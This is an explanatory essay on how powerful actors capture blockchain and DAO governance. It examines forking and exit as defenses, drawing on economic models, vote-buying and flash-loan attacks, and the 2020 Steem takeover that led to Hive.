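# Forking and exit as a defense when a powerful actor captures decentralized governance

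## What do forking, exit and capture mean in a system run by consensus?

A consensus system is a network whose computers agree on one shared record by following a fixed rule. The best-known kind is a blockchain, which records transactions without a central operator. The rule gives influence to whoever holds a scarce resource, usually computing power, coins or votes. A participant, or a group acting as one, that gathers enough of this resource can capture the system, which means making its decisions against the interests of the other participants. The others can leave (exit), copy the record and the software and carry on without the captor (a fork), or agree among themselves to undo what the captor did (a reversal). How much these responses help depends on what the captor controls, which depends on how the system produces its record.

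### How a shared ledger works

*Bitcoin* (2008), by the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto, introduced the first blockchain and defined a coin as a chain of digital signatures. Each owner holds a private key, which is a secret number, and passes the coin on by signing the transfer with it. Anyone can check the signature, but it doesn't show whether the owner had already signed the same coin over to someone else. A bank solves this problem by keeping the only ledger, whereas Bitcoin relies on its computers, called nodes, to agree on the order of all transactions. The nodes group transactions into blocks, and each block contains a hash of the previous one, a short fingerprint that changes if the contents change. Anyone who changes an old block must therefore redo every later block as well.

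The nodes still need a rule for who adds the next block. Under proof of work, miners race to solve a numerical puzzle by trial and error, and the winner adds a block and collects new coins. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to the computing power spent, which Nakamoto summed up as "one-CPU-one-vote". In practice most miners direct their machines to a mining pool, a firm that evens out their income and chooses which blocks to work on, so fewer parties control the votes than own the machines. *Corporate Capture of Blockchain Governance* (Ferreira, Li and Nikolowa, 2019, revised 2022) lists pools that together supplied 86% of Bitcoin's computing power in March 2021. All but one had known links to Bitmain, a Chinese maker of mining machines.

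Proof of stake relies on money instead of machines. Validators lock up coins as a deposit, and the software picks one to propose the next block, with larger deposits giving better odds. Other validators then attest to the block. A validator who signs two conflicting blocks can lose some or all of the deposit, a penalty called slashing. Pishdar and Manzoor (2026) explain in *Why No Consensus on Consensus?* that several of these networks also treat certain checkpoints as final, which protects old history from being rewritten more strongly than the accumulation of later blocks alone.

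Under delegated proof of stake, coin holders elect a small group of producers who take turns making blocks. This makes the network fast, but Pishdar and Manzoor warn that it also leaves the network open to cartels. Someone with enough coins can elect the whole group, as happened in 2020 on the blogging network Steem.

Under all these rules, many participants never produce a block. Some run nodes that check each new block and reject any that breaks the rules. Others only hold coins, often through a custodian, which is a company such as an exchange that keeps its customers' keys.

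### What a captor can take over

A powerful actor can capture block production, token holders' votes, a treasury or contract on the chain, or the software together with the social consensus around it. Social consensus is the agreement among people about which chain and rules count as the real ones.

A captor of block production decides which transactions enter the record and in what order. It can censor people by leaving out their payments for as long as it holds the majority. It can also cheat an exchange by depositing coins, trading them for something else and withdrawing it, then publishing a longer branch of blocks that omits the deposit. Nodes follow the branch with the most work behind it, so the exchange loses the coins.

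Nakamoto calculated the probability of such a catch-up. Let *p* be the chance that honest miners find the next block and *q* the chance that the attacker does. An attacker *z* blocks behind eventually catches up with probability (*q*/*p*)^*z* if *p* is larger than *q*, and with certainty otherwise. Nakamoto then allowed for blocks that the attacker prepares in secret while the recipient waits. To keep the risk below 0.1%, a recipient has to wait for 5 blocks against an attacker with 10% of the computing power, 24 blocks against one with 30%, and 340 against one with 45%. No wait is long enough if the attacker has half the computing power or more.

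Even then the captor cannot spend other people's coins without their keys. Honest nodes reject any block that contains a forged signature or coins created outside the rules, however much work went into it. Nakamoto's conclusion that an attacker can only try to take back money the attacker recently spent understates the threat because it omits censorship. The explainer Teach Me Bitcoin lists control over the inclusion and ordering of everyone's transactions among a majority's powers.

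Token votes matter most in a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), where token holders vote on funds and rules held in programs on a blockchain. Many DAOs run on Ethereum, a blockchain that executes programs as well as payments. According to the network's own guide, *Introduction to Ethereum governance*, proposals in some forms of token voting are already written as code and take effect automatically once holders approve them. In these systems, a majority holder can pay out the treasury or rewrite the voting rules, as far as the program allows. The majority holder normally can't take coins from members' own wallets or control the blocks of the underlying network, since the DAO is only one of that network's users. Delegated proof of stake offers less protection because token holders elect the block producers.

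An attacker can also take a treasury's coins without any vote. A smart contract holds the coins and is programmed to release them when someone meets its conditions, but a flaw in the program may let an attacker withdraw them in a way its writers never intended. In 2016 an attacker used such a flaw to drain over 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, from a contract named The DAO. The attacker didn't need any power over blocks and didn't gain any over other people's contracts. The withdrawals looked like valid transactions to every node on the network.

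Control of the software and the social consensus gives the broadest power. Nodes run a program that rejects transfers without the owner's signature, so somebody who could get everyone to run a different program could issue new coins or move existing ones without keys. Ethereum's community moved coins this way to refund the victims of the theft from The DAO. People are protected because this power is divided among several groups. *Introduction to Ethereum governance* lists how each group can resist a change: developers can decline to write it, node operators can decline to run it, and users can stop transacting on the chain. According to *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus*, a study of how Bitcoin changes its rules, the maintainers of the main software have little power to push a change through but a good deal of power to veto one. The study attributes a different kind of power to large exchanges,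 since they choose which branch trades under the name bitcoin.

An actor can capture a system for profit without wanting to damage it. Ferreira and colleagues model a firm that both sells mining machines and runs a pool. The firm gains from keeping pool fees low, because miners then have more money to spend on machines. Low fees also attract computing power to the pool, which the firm uses to vote for rules that make its machines cheaper to build. If the coin's price is high enough, the firm does this even though the rules lower that price. Individual miners could leave the pool, but each is small and would rather let others do so. Ferreira and colleagues assume that a simple majority of computing power settles the rules, but they also report a case where it did not. In 2017, SegWit2x, a proposal to change Bitcoin, had the support of 100% of miners, but its backers dropped it because other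 stakeholders would not go along.

### How a ledger splits

Programmers use "fork" for several events with very different consequences. In a small example ledger, Ana owns 10 coins, Ben 20 and Carla 70 at block 100, and no block may hold more than 1,000 transactions.

Suppose the developers lower the limit to 500. Old software still accepts the smaller blocks, so this is a soft fork, a tightening of the rules. People can upgrade slowly. *Analyzing Bitcoin Consensus* puts the median time for a Bitcoin node to upgrade at about 40 weeks. If most miners enforce the new limit, their branch grows fastest and the old nodes follow it without detecting the change. Someone who captures block production can exploit this, because a rule like "No block may contain a payment from Ana" is also a tightening, and a majority of producers can impose it without anyone else's agreement.

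Now suppose the developers raise the limit to 2,000. Old software rejects the first block with 1,500 transactions, so this is a hard fork. If everybody upgrades, the network stays whole, as it did when Bitcoin made such a change in 2010. If some refuse, they build their own block 101 on block 100, and two networks then run side by side. According to Coin Center, a cryptocurrency policy research group, both sides recognize every transaction from before the split, and afterwards each applies its own rules. Every holder therefore owns coins on both branches. Ana can pay Ben 4 coins on the new branch and still have all 10 on the old one, provided the new software marks its transactions so that nobody can replay the payment on the old branch.

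| Holder | Block 100, before the split | Old branch, after Ana's payment | New branch, after Ana's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Ben | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| Carla | 70 | 70 | 70 |

If Carla is the captor and influence depends on how many coins a person holds, the plain copy leaves her with a majority on both branches unless the new rules also cancel or freeze her coins.

The split also does not double anybody's wealth, because each branch has its own price. According to an essay on the blog Kwokchain, the two currencies together were worth more after Bitcoin's 2017 forks than the old one had been, though the essay leaves open whether this was a temporary feature of the market. Ferreira and colleagues note that when Bitcoin Cash, one of the offshoots, split in November 2018, the prices of both halves fell steeply. Unlike Ana, later buyers usually buy coins on one branch only,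 and so bet on it against the other.

In a reorganization, nodes drop recent blocks and switch to a longer branch without changing any rules. This routinely happens by accident when two miners find a block at nearly the same moment. The nodes disagree for a while about which came first, until one branch grows longer and they all switch to it. The exchange fraud described above causes a reorganization on purpose.

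In a reversal, by contrast, people decide to undo transactions that the network's rules had accepted. Suppose Carla drains Ana's 10 coins from a faulty contract in block 101, and Ben pays his rent in the same block. The community can discard block 101 and start again from block 100. This rollback returns Ana's coins but also cancels Ben's rent payment. Alternatively, the community can keep the block and add a rule that moves the 10 coins back to Ana. This leaves Ben's payment in place but openly rewrites a balance. Ethereum chose the second option in 2016. Some of its users refused the change and kept the old chain going as Ethereum Classic.

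### Leaving with a copy

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of such choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with a firm, an organization or a state can leave (exit) or complain and press for change from within (voice). Loyalty makes them less likely to leave and more likely to use voice. *Effective Voice* (Frey and Schneider, 2020) adds a distinction between voice that only expresses and persuades and voice that binds, such as a vote. Capture takes away binding voice. The minority can still protest and vote, but its votes no longer decide anything.

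*New Online Communities* (2023), a study of voting in DAOs, observes that exit from a DAO typically means selling one's tokens. Selling is quick and requires only a willing buyer. However, the price may already have fallen because of the capture, and the buyer may be the captor, who then gains a larger share of the votes. The sellers also leave the records, software and user community they built together under the captor's control.

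Dissatisfied users who leave an ordinary platform have to start from nothing, but a fork lets them take much of the existing system with them. *Exit, voice, and forking* (Berg and Berg, 2020) describes a fork as group secession that copies an existing set of institutions and gives the new society a shared history with the old. Fred Ehrsam's *Blockchain Governance* calls selling the weak form of exit and forking the strong form, and compares a fork to Facebook letting a competitor take its entire database and code.

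Writers disagree about whether forking is purely a form of exit. A post on the blog Continuations describes forking as exit and voting as voice, with forking as a last resort when votes have failed. The Kwokchain essay describes forking as a mixture of exit and voice that makes both easier, and the way forks work supports this reading. Anyone can copy open-source code with a single command, as Frey and Schneider point out, but getting other people to move is hard, and a ledger that nobody else accepts is worthless. Those who fork have to propose new rules, argue for them and win over users and exchanges before leaving is useful. Threatening to fork is also a form of voice, and the threat may restrain a captor even if nobody carries it out.

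Programmers were forking open-source projects, copying them and taking them in new directions, long before blockchains existed. Berg and Berg cite a survey of 566 forked programs in which only 4 of 381 identifiable motives were disagreements or breaches of trust. In a sample of 26 larger and more mature projects, though, problems of governance or cultural differences accounted for 46% of forks. That figure is rough because the sample is small, but large projects are more like a blockchain with many users and a lot of money at stake.

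*Disruptive Secession Displaced*, a study of forks on the largest cryptocurrency networks, documents the hard fork's decline as networks mature. Early writers had considered it an easy and credible way to leave. Businesses and the issuers of stablecoins, tokens that track the price of a currency such as the dollar, invest in one particular chain, and copying the ledger does not transfer their commitments to the new chain. The political scientist Leonard Schoppa argues in *Taking Voice Seriously* that people can have power even when leaving is hard, because those with few ways out have more reason to organize and make themselves heard.

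## Why might the threat of a fork restrain someone who holds a majority?

Anyone who buys a majority of a network's coins also becomes its largest investor. If the other participants move to a fork that excludes the buyer, those coins lose much of their value. A buyer who expects this may not take control at all, or may use it mildly enough that people stay. The threat works only if the buyer has something to lose and believes that people would leave.

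Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave an early version of the argument in *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015). He called a system objective if its computers rely only on the published data and the rules. One example is a contract that needs the temperature in San Francisco. Voters deposit coins and report a number, and everyone who gives the majority's answer earns a fee. If 80% of the voters lie, the published data look the same as if 80% were honest and 20% were lying. People outside the system can usually tell the two cases apart, but an objective system has to accept the majority's answer in both, so a large enough attacker can exploit it without losing anything.

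Buterin's remedy was to split the system into two copies when voters disagree, so that each side gets the result it voted for. Each copy has its own currency, and users decide which copy to use. Honest voters hold more of one currency, and liars hold more of the other. Users would rather put their questions to honest voters, so the currency on the honest voters' copy should fetch a higher price. Devices that cannot determine which side is honest can follow the price. An attacker could distort the price only by outbidding everyone else combined, and would end up with tokens that almost nobody wants.

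Splitting over every question would be impractical, so Buterin kept the fork as a last resort. A voter who thinks the majority lied can force a split by staking 50 times the question fee. In Buterin's payoff table, an honest voter who does this alone against a lying majority gains 55 times the fee, while going along with the lie earns one fee. Voters who know this have no reason to lie, so the split never has to happen. But these payoffs depend on users quickly abandoning the false branch, and a majority holder might doubt that they would.

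In the essay, Buterin hoped to remove only the profit an attacker can make inside the system, and conceded that nobody can account for every way to profit outside it. He also limited the remedy to systems that don't control another system's assets, because a fork cannot duplicate those. Members of a DAO, for example, can copy its program and voting tokens, but the ether in its treasury exists only on Ethereum, and the captor's majority can still spend it.

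### What a captor stands to lose

A simple illustration shows how much exit it takes to make capture unprofitable. A captor pays *A* for the coins that give control and would gain *G* from using it if everyone stayed. If a share *f* of the system's value leaves, the captor keeps only the fraction 1 − *f* of both the coins' value and the gain. The captor's profit is then (1 − *f*)(*A* + *G*) − *A*, which is positive only if

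*G* > *A* · *f* / (1 − *f*).

The table applies this to a captor who pays 100 million dollars. Its last column covers a captor who collects the whole gain before anyone can leave. Exit then reduces only the value of the coins, and capture is profitable when *G* exceeds *A* · *f*.

| Share of value that leaves | Gain needed if people leave first | Gain needed if the captor collects first |
|---|---|---|
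| 10% | 11 million | 10 million |
| 50% | 100 million | 50 million |
| 90% | 900 million | 90 million |

If nearly everyone leaves in time, only an enormous gain would justify buying a majority. The threat of exit is a much weaker deterrent against a captor who acts quickly, as many DAOs allow. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 DAOs with large treasuries, 24 of which vote on the blockchain itself. Nine of those 24 let a decision take effect as soon as it passes. The rest wait between one and three days, which gives users some time to withdraw.

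The calculation also assumes that the fork cancels or freezes the captor's coins. If the fork instead copied every balance, the captor would own coins on both branches. If these together were worth as much as the old coins, exit would reduce only the captor's gain from the capture.

*Blockchain Governance: An Empirical Analysis of User Engagement on DAOs* (Falk, Pathan and colleagues, 2024) measures *A* for four large DAOs on Ethereum: the lending services Aave and Compound, the staking service Lido and the exchange Uniswap. It covers every vote from the earliest, in 2020, to December 2022. For each proposal, it calculates what an outsider would have had to pay for enough tokens to change the result. On most proposals, the cost was hundreds of millions of dollars.

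A buyer would probably pay more than this, because Falk and colleagues used the market price of the day and a purchase that large would drive the price up. They also assumed that existing voters would not change their votes. However, the figures apply only to outsiders. Voters cast about 5% of all tokens on a typical proposal, and the three or four largest voters could usually decide it together. Those voters wouldn't need to buy anything to capture the DAO, although they have large holdings to lose.

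### Can a high price invite capture?

The inequality suggests that a more expensive network is safer, since control costs more and the captor has more to lose. A model by Ferreira and colleagues, in which a machine maker votes through its mining pool, suggests the opposite. Two firms can each sell machines, run a pool or do both. In every round, the firms set their prices, miners buy machines and choose a pool, and the pools vote by simple majority between rules that make machines cheaper to produce and rules that keep the coin's price higher. The losing rules disappear, so the model contains no fork. The machine maker might instead be restrained by the fall in the coin's price when users dislike the outcome.

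This restraint is weakened because miners have already paid for their machines when the vote takes place, so the firm always votes for the rules that cut its costs, whatever it promised beforehand. It can reassure buyers only by giving up its majority, which means raising its pool fees at least to its rival's level so that miners go elsewhere. This is expensive because the low fees also help it sell machines.

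In the case where only one firm sells machines, keeping the majority pays for that firm if

Δ*λ* ≥ Δ*r* · *π*ᵈ − *r*(*π* − *π*ᵈ).

Here Δ*λ* is the firm's cost saving, *r* is the coin's price under the captured rules, and Δ*r* is how much higher the price would be under the better rules. The firm earns *π* for each dollar of the coin's price if it keeps its fees low, and a smaller amount, *π*ᵈ, if it raises them. The first term on the right is what the firm would earn from the higher price. The second is what it would lose by raising its fees, which grows with the coin's price.

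As an invented example, suppose *π* is 10, *π*ᵈ is 9 and capture lowers the coin's price by 100 dollars. If the captured coin trades at 500 dollars, the firm needs a cost saving of at least 400 dollars to make capture worthwhile. At 1,000 dollars it needs no saving. The rival pool could try to win the majority by cutting its fees, but that also costs more when the coin is expensive. So in the model, capture can persist however large the fall in price is, if the coin is expensive enough.

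That conclusion depends on measuring the fall in dollars rather than as a share of the price. A loss of 100 dollars matters less as the price rises, but people who leave a network take a share of its value with them. With the same numbers, if capture drives away more than a tenth of the coin's value, the right-hand side grows with the price, and a high price deters capture again. The model therefore works well for captors whose rules annoy users slightly, but less well for a captor who would drive half of them away.

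Ferreira and colleagues also test two ways of strengthening the restraint. In the first, miners remember how the firm voted, and after one bad vote they always expect it to vote badly again. The firm may then keep its promise, provided that Δ*r* · *π* is at least the cost saving. In the example, this would restrain a firm whose saving was no more than 1,000. But every potential miner would need to know the firm's past votes, which Ferreira and colleagues consider unrealistic when there are very many miners.

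In the second, some miners form a coalition and move to the rival pool. If the rival already attracts 40% of the miners, a randomly formed coalition of about a sixth of all miners is enough to overturn the majority. They will move only if the higher coin price is worth more to them than the lower fees they give up. So even people who can act together may stay with a captor who pays them well.

### Leaving only works if others leave too

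So far *f* has been a given number, but it depends on what people expect of each other. A second illustration treats leaving as a game. Being in a network that includes everyone is worth *v* to each member, and a smaller network is worth proportionally less. The captor charges everyone who stays a levy *t*, and moving to the fork costs *c*. If a share *x* of the members leave, someone who stays gets *v*(1 − *x*) − *t* and someone who leaves gets *vx* − *c*. Leaving is the better choice only if

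*x* > 1/2 + (*c* − *t*) / (2*v*).

With *v* = 100 and *c* = 20, a member facing a levy of 10 should leave only if they expect more than 55% of the others to leave. A levy of 60 lowers this threshold to 30%.

Everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes. At a levy of 60, each member gets 40 if everyone stays, and a member who left alone would get −20. If everyone leaves, each gets 80, and a member who stayed alone would get −60. All members would prefer that everyone leave, but no member can bring that about alone.

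If members expect 50% of the others to leave, the captor can charge a levy of up to 20 before leaving becomes worthwhile. The limit rises to 60 if they expect 30% to leave, and to 120 if they expect nobody to, which is more than the whole network is worth to them. Anything that changes these expectations, such as an announcement by a large exchange, can matter as much as the size of the levy.

Economists have tried to predict which of the two outcomes people will reach. *Blockchain Economics* (Abadi and Brunnermeier, 2018) models users who choose between two ledgers and prefer the one that others use. Each user receives slightly different information about how good the ledgers are, so nobody can be certain what the others will do. When network effects are strong and this uncertainty is very small, only one outcome remains. This method, applied to the example above, predicts that everyone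 leaves once the levy exceeds the cost of switching, so the captor could charge no more than 20.

Abadi and Brunnermeier use this model to explain why forks compete so strongly. The company that runs an ordinary ledger can charge fees up to the value of the records, such as a good credit history, that users would lose by leaving. A fork keeps those records, so users choose the ledger with the better terms. In the example, *c* falls to zero and the captor can't charge anything. In a separate model of currencies, they find that copied balances also help a new coin spread, because people who already own some of it have a reason to learn how to use it.

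This is the best case for the deterrence argument. It generously assumes that the developer who proposes the fork wants what the users want, and that anyone can start producing blocks, so producers go wherever the users go. Abadi and Brunnermeier show that the result fails when a closed group keeps the ledger. The group can punish members who start a cheaper fork by cutting its own fees until nobody earns anything. Suppose 20 producers share the fees equally and value each period's income at 90% of the previous period's. Any three or more of them who broke away would earn less from one good period on the fork than from staying in the group. The elected producers of a delegated proof-of-stake network are in a similar position, although voters can replace them.

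People also differ in how much they mind what the captor does. *The Political Economy of Blockchain Governance* (Lee, Moroz and Parkes, 2020) models users as points on a line, according to the rules they prefer. Users benefit from rules close to their preference and from sharing a network with many others. In this model, a fork that proposes a large change can attract more people than one that proposes a small change. Even the users who want change most won't join a small network for a small improvement. If the improvement is large enough to persuade them, the fork grows and becomes more attractive to others.

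Lee and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation for events at Bitcoin. Between 2010 and 2017, attempted forks that would have raised the block size limit from 1 megabyte to 2, 4 or 7 all failed, while Bitcoin Cash, with a limit of 8 megabytes, survived. A captor could therefore avoid a fork by taking only a little, since the members who object most would then find the fork too small to be worth joining. Lee and colleagues leave out proposals very close to the existing rules, because several outcomes are possible there and the model can't be used to predict which will occur. Members under a mild captor may well be in that situation.

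Exchanges make the result more extreme because they list only some of the thousands of coins that exist. Lee and colleagues model this by assuming that a coin is useless below a minimum number of users. If the minimum is 20% of users, a fork that would otherwise attract 15% attracts nobody. A fork that would otherwise attract 85% leaves the original chain below the minimum, so everybody moves, including those who would rather have stayed. The minimum can therefore eliminate either a small fork or a captor's chain. Lee and colleagues also show that someone may propose a doomed fork to draw attention away from a better one. A captor could use this tactic to divide the opposition.

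### Votes without a stake

The deterrent depends on the captor owning what the fork would devalue. A captor who rents the votes for a fee avoids this risk. Suppose 90% of the value leaves before the captor can collect, leaving a tenth of the planned gain. A captor who bought control for $100 million also loses $90 million on that holding, so the planned gain must exceed $900 million to make the capture profitable. For a captor who rented the same votes for $1 million, it must exceed $10 million. If the renter collects before the value leaves, any gain above the fee is profit.

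Traders can come close to this by holding tokens only briefly. Pahari and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy tokens, propose a harmful change, vote for it and then sell immediately, with little or no loss. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a study of democracy in DAOs, cites preliminary evidence that some voters held their tokens only for the duration of a single proposal.

Borrowing tokens costs even less. In a flash loan, a program lends any available amount without collateral, provided the borrower repays it within the same transaction. *Towards Secure and Trustworthy DAOs for Cross-Chain Governance* (2026) describes attackers who use such loans to gain voting power briefly and unwind the position after the proposal goes through. This works only where the rules count votes from tokens acquired moments earlier. Exchanges can sometimes vote with their customers' coins, as several did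 on Steem in 2020.

The attackers of Compound in July 2024 used both bought and borrowed tokens. According to Pahari and colleagues, 29 wallets gathered 563,790 tokens from four exchanges over about four months, and the attackers borrowed another 118,089 through Compound itself. Two of their proposals had already failed, and fewer people voted against each new one. On the third attempt, 82% of the votes in favor arrived in the last 34 minutes. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, less than half the number of borrowed tokens. Most of the attackers' votes came from tokens they had bought, so they had a lot to lose, but this didn't deter them.

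Pahari and colleagues also reviewed ten attacks in which someone acquired tokens to take over a vote. Five failed, and in each of those a trusted party had the power to veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. In one of the successful attacks, somebody held a veto but didn't use it. Still, vetoes seem to have protected DAO treasuries better than the prospect of members leaving. Compound's members appointed someone with a veto after the attack. Pahari and colleagues found 15 DAOs with no such safeguard.

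An attacker can also buy votes without buying the tokens. *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs*, a 2018 post on the Hacking Distributed blog, includes a working program for this. Holders lock their ether in a contract, which votes as the buyer wishes and then returns all the ether with a bribe. The program was written for the coin-weighted poll that Ethereum had used to gauge opinion during the dispute over The DAO. A captor who can buy a poll like this can also make a popular fork look unpopular.

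Anyone can see how many votes were bought through a public contract, but Hacking Distributed also describes a hidden version, which it calls a Dark DAO. Members run a wallet on a secure chip that can prove which program it is running. The wallet votes as instructed, and the organizers pay the members without outsiders being able to count them. Practical obstacles include possible flaws in the chips and the need for a license from Intel, whose hardware the design used. The post demonstrated what was possible but did not report that anyone had bought votes this way.

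Some bribes may cost the attacker nothing. Buterin mentions such an attack on contracts that reward voters for agreeing with the majority. The attacker promises to pay slightly more than the normal reward to anyone who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. If voters believe the attacker has the money, voting for the false answer is the better choice whatever the others do. The false answer then wins, so the attacker owes nothing.

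Rules that favor small holders can make bribery easier. Under quadratic voting, a person's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so someone with 100 tokens has 10 votes and someone with one token has one. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025) proves that this can lower the cost of a successful bribe if enough small voters don't care about the result. Their votes carry more weight than they would under one vote per token, but they still sell them for the same price.

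Another approach is to make voters keep their tokens. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) describes DAOs that give votes only to people who lock up their tokens. In some, the number of votes depends on the length of the lock and falls as the lock nears its end. A captor then can't sell right after the vote and has to bear its consequences. But the lock also applies to everyone else who wants to vote, so it slows the exit that was supposed to deter the captor.

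### Captors who profit from the damage

Some captors with a large stake have no reason to fear a fork because they have sold the coin short, which means borrowing coins, selling them and buying them back later at a lower price. *Slaying the Dragon* points out that a short seller can vote for harmful proposals and profit from the fall in price. Hacking Distributed describes a hypothetical hidden cartel that gathers coins up to a secret threshold and then tells its members to sell short.

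A captor who has sold the coin short can profit when others leave. Suppose a captor has paid 100 million dollars for control, would gain 20 million if everyone stayed, and has sold 150 million dollars' worth of the same coin short. If half the value leaves, the captor's coins lose 50 million and the gain shrinks to 10 million, but the short position earns 75 million, for a total profit of 35 million. If 90% leaves, the profit rises to 47 million. More exit makes the captor richer whenever the short position is larger than the price paid for control plus the gain (*A* + *G*), which here is 120 million. The main obstacle is borrowing and selling that many coins without moving the price or alerting the lenders and buyers.

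Profits from outside the system can have the same effect without a short position. *Concave is the New Linear* (2026), an analysis of how much voting power an attacker can buy, notes that attackers usually make their money outside the governance system, for example by draining a treasury. They may not mind if the voting token becomes worthless. A competing project, which Falk and colleagues mention as a possible attacker, might even attack in order to drive users away. The threat of a fork does not deter such attackers, so forking is useful only for letting people save what they can.

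## What did users save and lose when they left Steem for Hive?

Justin Sun, the founder of a rival blockchain named TRON, took control of Steem, a blockchain for blogging, on 2 March 2020. On 20 March his opponents started a copy named Hive, which left out the coins he had bought. Users who moved to Hive kept their balances, usernames and old posts. But they left the original network under Sun's control, and the threat of a fork had not deterred him from taking it.

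### The founding company's coins

Steem opened in March 2016. Its main application, Steemit, resembles the discussion site Reddit, except that the network regularly pays STEEM coins to the people who write the most popular posts. Users stake coins to get voting power, which they use to decide which posts earn money and to elect the block producers.

Steemit Inc., the company that launched the network, mined a large stock of coins for itself at the start. By 2020 this stock came to about 74 million STEEM, a fifth of the supply. *Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* (Li, Xu et al., 2024) reports that the company had promised not to vote with these coins. Its main account had not voted since August 2016, but nothing in the software enforced the promise.

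Other users would have struggled to outvote the company if it broke its word. Li and colleagues calculated that a coin staked in Steem's first week gave 1,000,000 units of voting power, while a coin staked since December 2016 has given only about 2,000. In their example, a voter who came later invested more than ten times as many coins as one who staked mostly in the first week, but had about a thirty-ninth of the voting power. *Proof-of-Stake In Practice* (2020), a post on DSHR's Blog, cites a report from MIT in which less than 2% of accounts held more than 90% of all staked coins.

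On 14 February 2020, Steemit announced a partnership with TRON, and Steemit's chairman said on social media that he had sold the company to Sun. According to a HackerNoon account written from Hive's side, the sale was secret even from Steemit's staff. Sun wanted to bring Steem's users into TRON's network and had made no promise about the coins.

The producers responded on 24 February with a soft fork, version 0.22.2 of the software. It stopped five accounts, including the company's main one, from voting in elections or transferring coins. The producers did this to prevent a capture, but a captor could have used the same power to censor opponents.

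### Sun's case against the freeze

Steemit's new management called the soft fork "criminal and illegal" in a blog post quoted in The Block's *Tron takeover?*. It accused the producers of singling out a handful of accounts, taking away the owners' rights over their property, and threatening a hard fork that would cancel coins.

Sun's complaint about the freeze was reasonable. He had paid for the coins and had not yet used them against anyone. Steemit had made the promise not to vote with them, and no court had decided whether that promise bound a buyer. The freeze also went further than the promise, because it stopped Sun from selling the coins as well as voting with them.

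A ban on voting alone would have been easy to evade, because the soft fork applied to particular accounts and Sun could have moved the coins to new ones and voted from there. The block producers also had good reason to act early, since a holder with enough votes could replace them before they could respond. Other users had bought STEEM on the understanding that a fifth of the supply would stay out of elections. The producers protected that understanding by taking away a buyer's control of his property without a hearing.

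### How one holder could fill every seat

Steem had 21 block producers. Coin holders elected 20 of them, and the last seat rotated among the runners-up. Any rule change needed the approval of 17 producers. Each holder could vote for up to 30 candidates, and each vote carried the full weight of the holder's stake.

Suppose one holder with 51 coins votes for a list of 20 candidates, and the holders of the other 49 coins all vote for a different list. The single holder's candidates get 51 votes each and the others get 49, so the single holder fills all 20 elected seats with barely more than half of the coins. Holders could also assign their voting power to another account, called a proxy, which made it easy to combine the votes of several large accounts.

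Sun couldn't use his own coins while the freeze was in force, so he needed somebody else's. Three exchanges, Binance, Huobi and Poloniex, held large amounts of STEEM for their customers. *How Hard is Takeover in DPoS Blockchains?* (Li, Palanisamy and colleagues, 2023) uses the blockchain's records to reconstruct the takeover on 2 March, which lasted 44 minutes.

During the first 27 minutes, three accounts staked coins worth $7,469,573. These three and six others passed their voting power to a single proxy. Over the next 8 minutes, the proxy voted for 20 candidates who had had almost no support. All 20 went to the top of the ranking, and every former leader dropped exactly 20 places. In the last 9 minutes, the new producers approved another version of the software, 0.22.5, which lifted the freeze. Sun then used his coins to vote for the new producers as well, which gave them a lead that opponents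 could hardly overcome.

The three exchanges staked over 42 million STEEM in total, according to The Block, at a value of about 18 cents a coin. Changpeng Zhao, then the head of Binance, said he had approved the change beforehand because he took it for a routine upgrade. He denied that Binance had received any payment and said it would probably withdraw its votes. Binance and Huobi withdrew theirs almost immediately, but Poloniex kept voting for about two and a half months. The withdrawals came too late to reverse the takeover, because Sun's own coins could vote by then.

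The exchanges could withdraw their votes sooner than they could withdraw their customers' coins. Steem released staked coins in 13 weekly installments, so an exchange that had staked customers' deposits could not promptly repay everyone who asked for their coins back. Steemit's team proposed an emergency hard fork that would shorten the wait to between one and three days.

Buterin called the episode a "de facto bribe attack", in which exchanges offer customers convenience and take their votes in return. The customers, who owned the coins, bore the risk that their price would fall. Sun gained the use of 42 million votes without buying them.

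*Blockchain Takeovers in Web 3.0* describes a search for accounts that had not voted for at least a year and then suddenly voted for a list of candidates nobody had used before. The search found nine on the day of the takeover, including the three exchanges and three of the accounts that the soft fork had frozen. Most users knew that these accounts held a lot of coins but expected them to stay neutral. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), uses the term "whale activation" for the general danger that a large holder who has never voted suddenly starts voting.

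### Would a different voting rule have stopped the takeover?

Li and colleagues model a takeover as a game between an attacker and a group of cooperating defenders. The defenders distribute their votes first. The attacker sees those votes on the blockchain and calculates how many coins it needs to beat them. On Steem, the attacker must win 17 of the 20 elected seats to change the rules, so the defenders can stop it by holding four. Each side does best by supporting its candidates equally, with four candidates for the defenders and 17 for the attacker.

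Let *p* be the number of coins the defenders have, *v* the number of candidates each holder may vote for, *n* the number of elected seats and *t* the number of approvals a new rule needs. The attacker then needs

*R* = *p* · min(*v*, *n* − *t* + 1) / (*n* − *t* + 1) · *t* / min(*v*, *t*)

coins. The first fraction shows how much of their strength the defenders can put behind every seat they need. The second shows how many times over the attacker has to pay because each coin can't support all 17 candidates at once. With Steem's limit of 30 votes, both fractions equal 1, so the attacker needs only as many coins as the defenders have. With a limit of four votes, the first fraction is still 1 but the second rises to 17/4, or 4.25.

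The table applies the formula to defenders with 40 million coins.

| Candidates each holder may vote for | Votes behind each of the four defended seats | Coins the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 million | 40 million |
| 10 | 40 million | 68 million |
| 4 | 40 million | 170 million |
| 1 | 10 million | 170 million |

In the model, lowering the limit below four doesn't help further because it weakens both sides equally. The same kind of limit would raise the number of coins an attacker needs to 2.14 times the defenders' holdings on EOSIO, another delegated proof-of-stake network, and to 2.11 times on TRON.

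Real voters seldom cooperate this well before an attack, so Li and colleagues also measured how many coins an attacker would have needed on each day from July 2018 to July 2020 if other voters didn't change their votes. Under Steem's actual rule, the attacker could leave the three most popular producers in place and needed only enough coins to outvote the fourth. More than half of voters made this easier by consistently supporting fewer than three candidates, although they could have supported 30 with the same coins.

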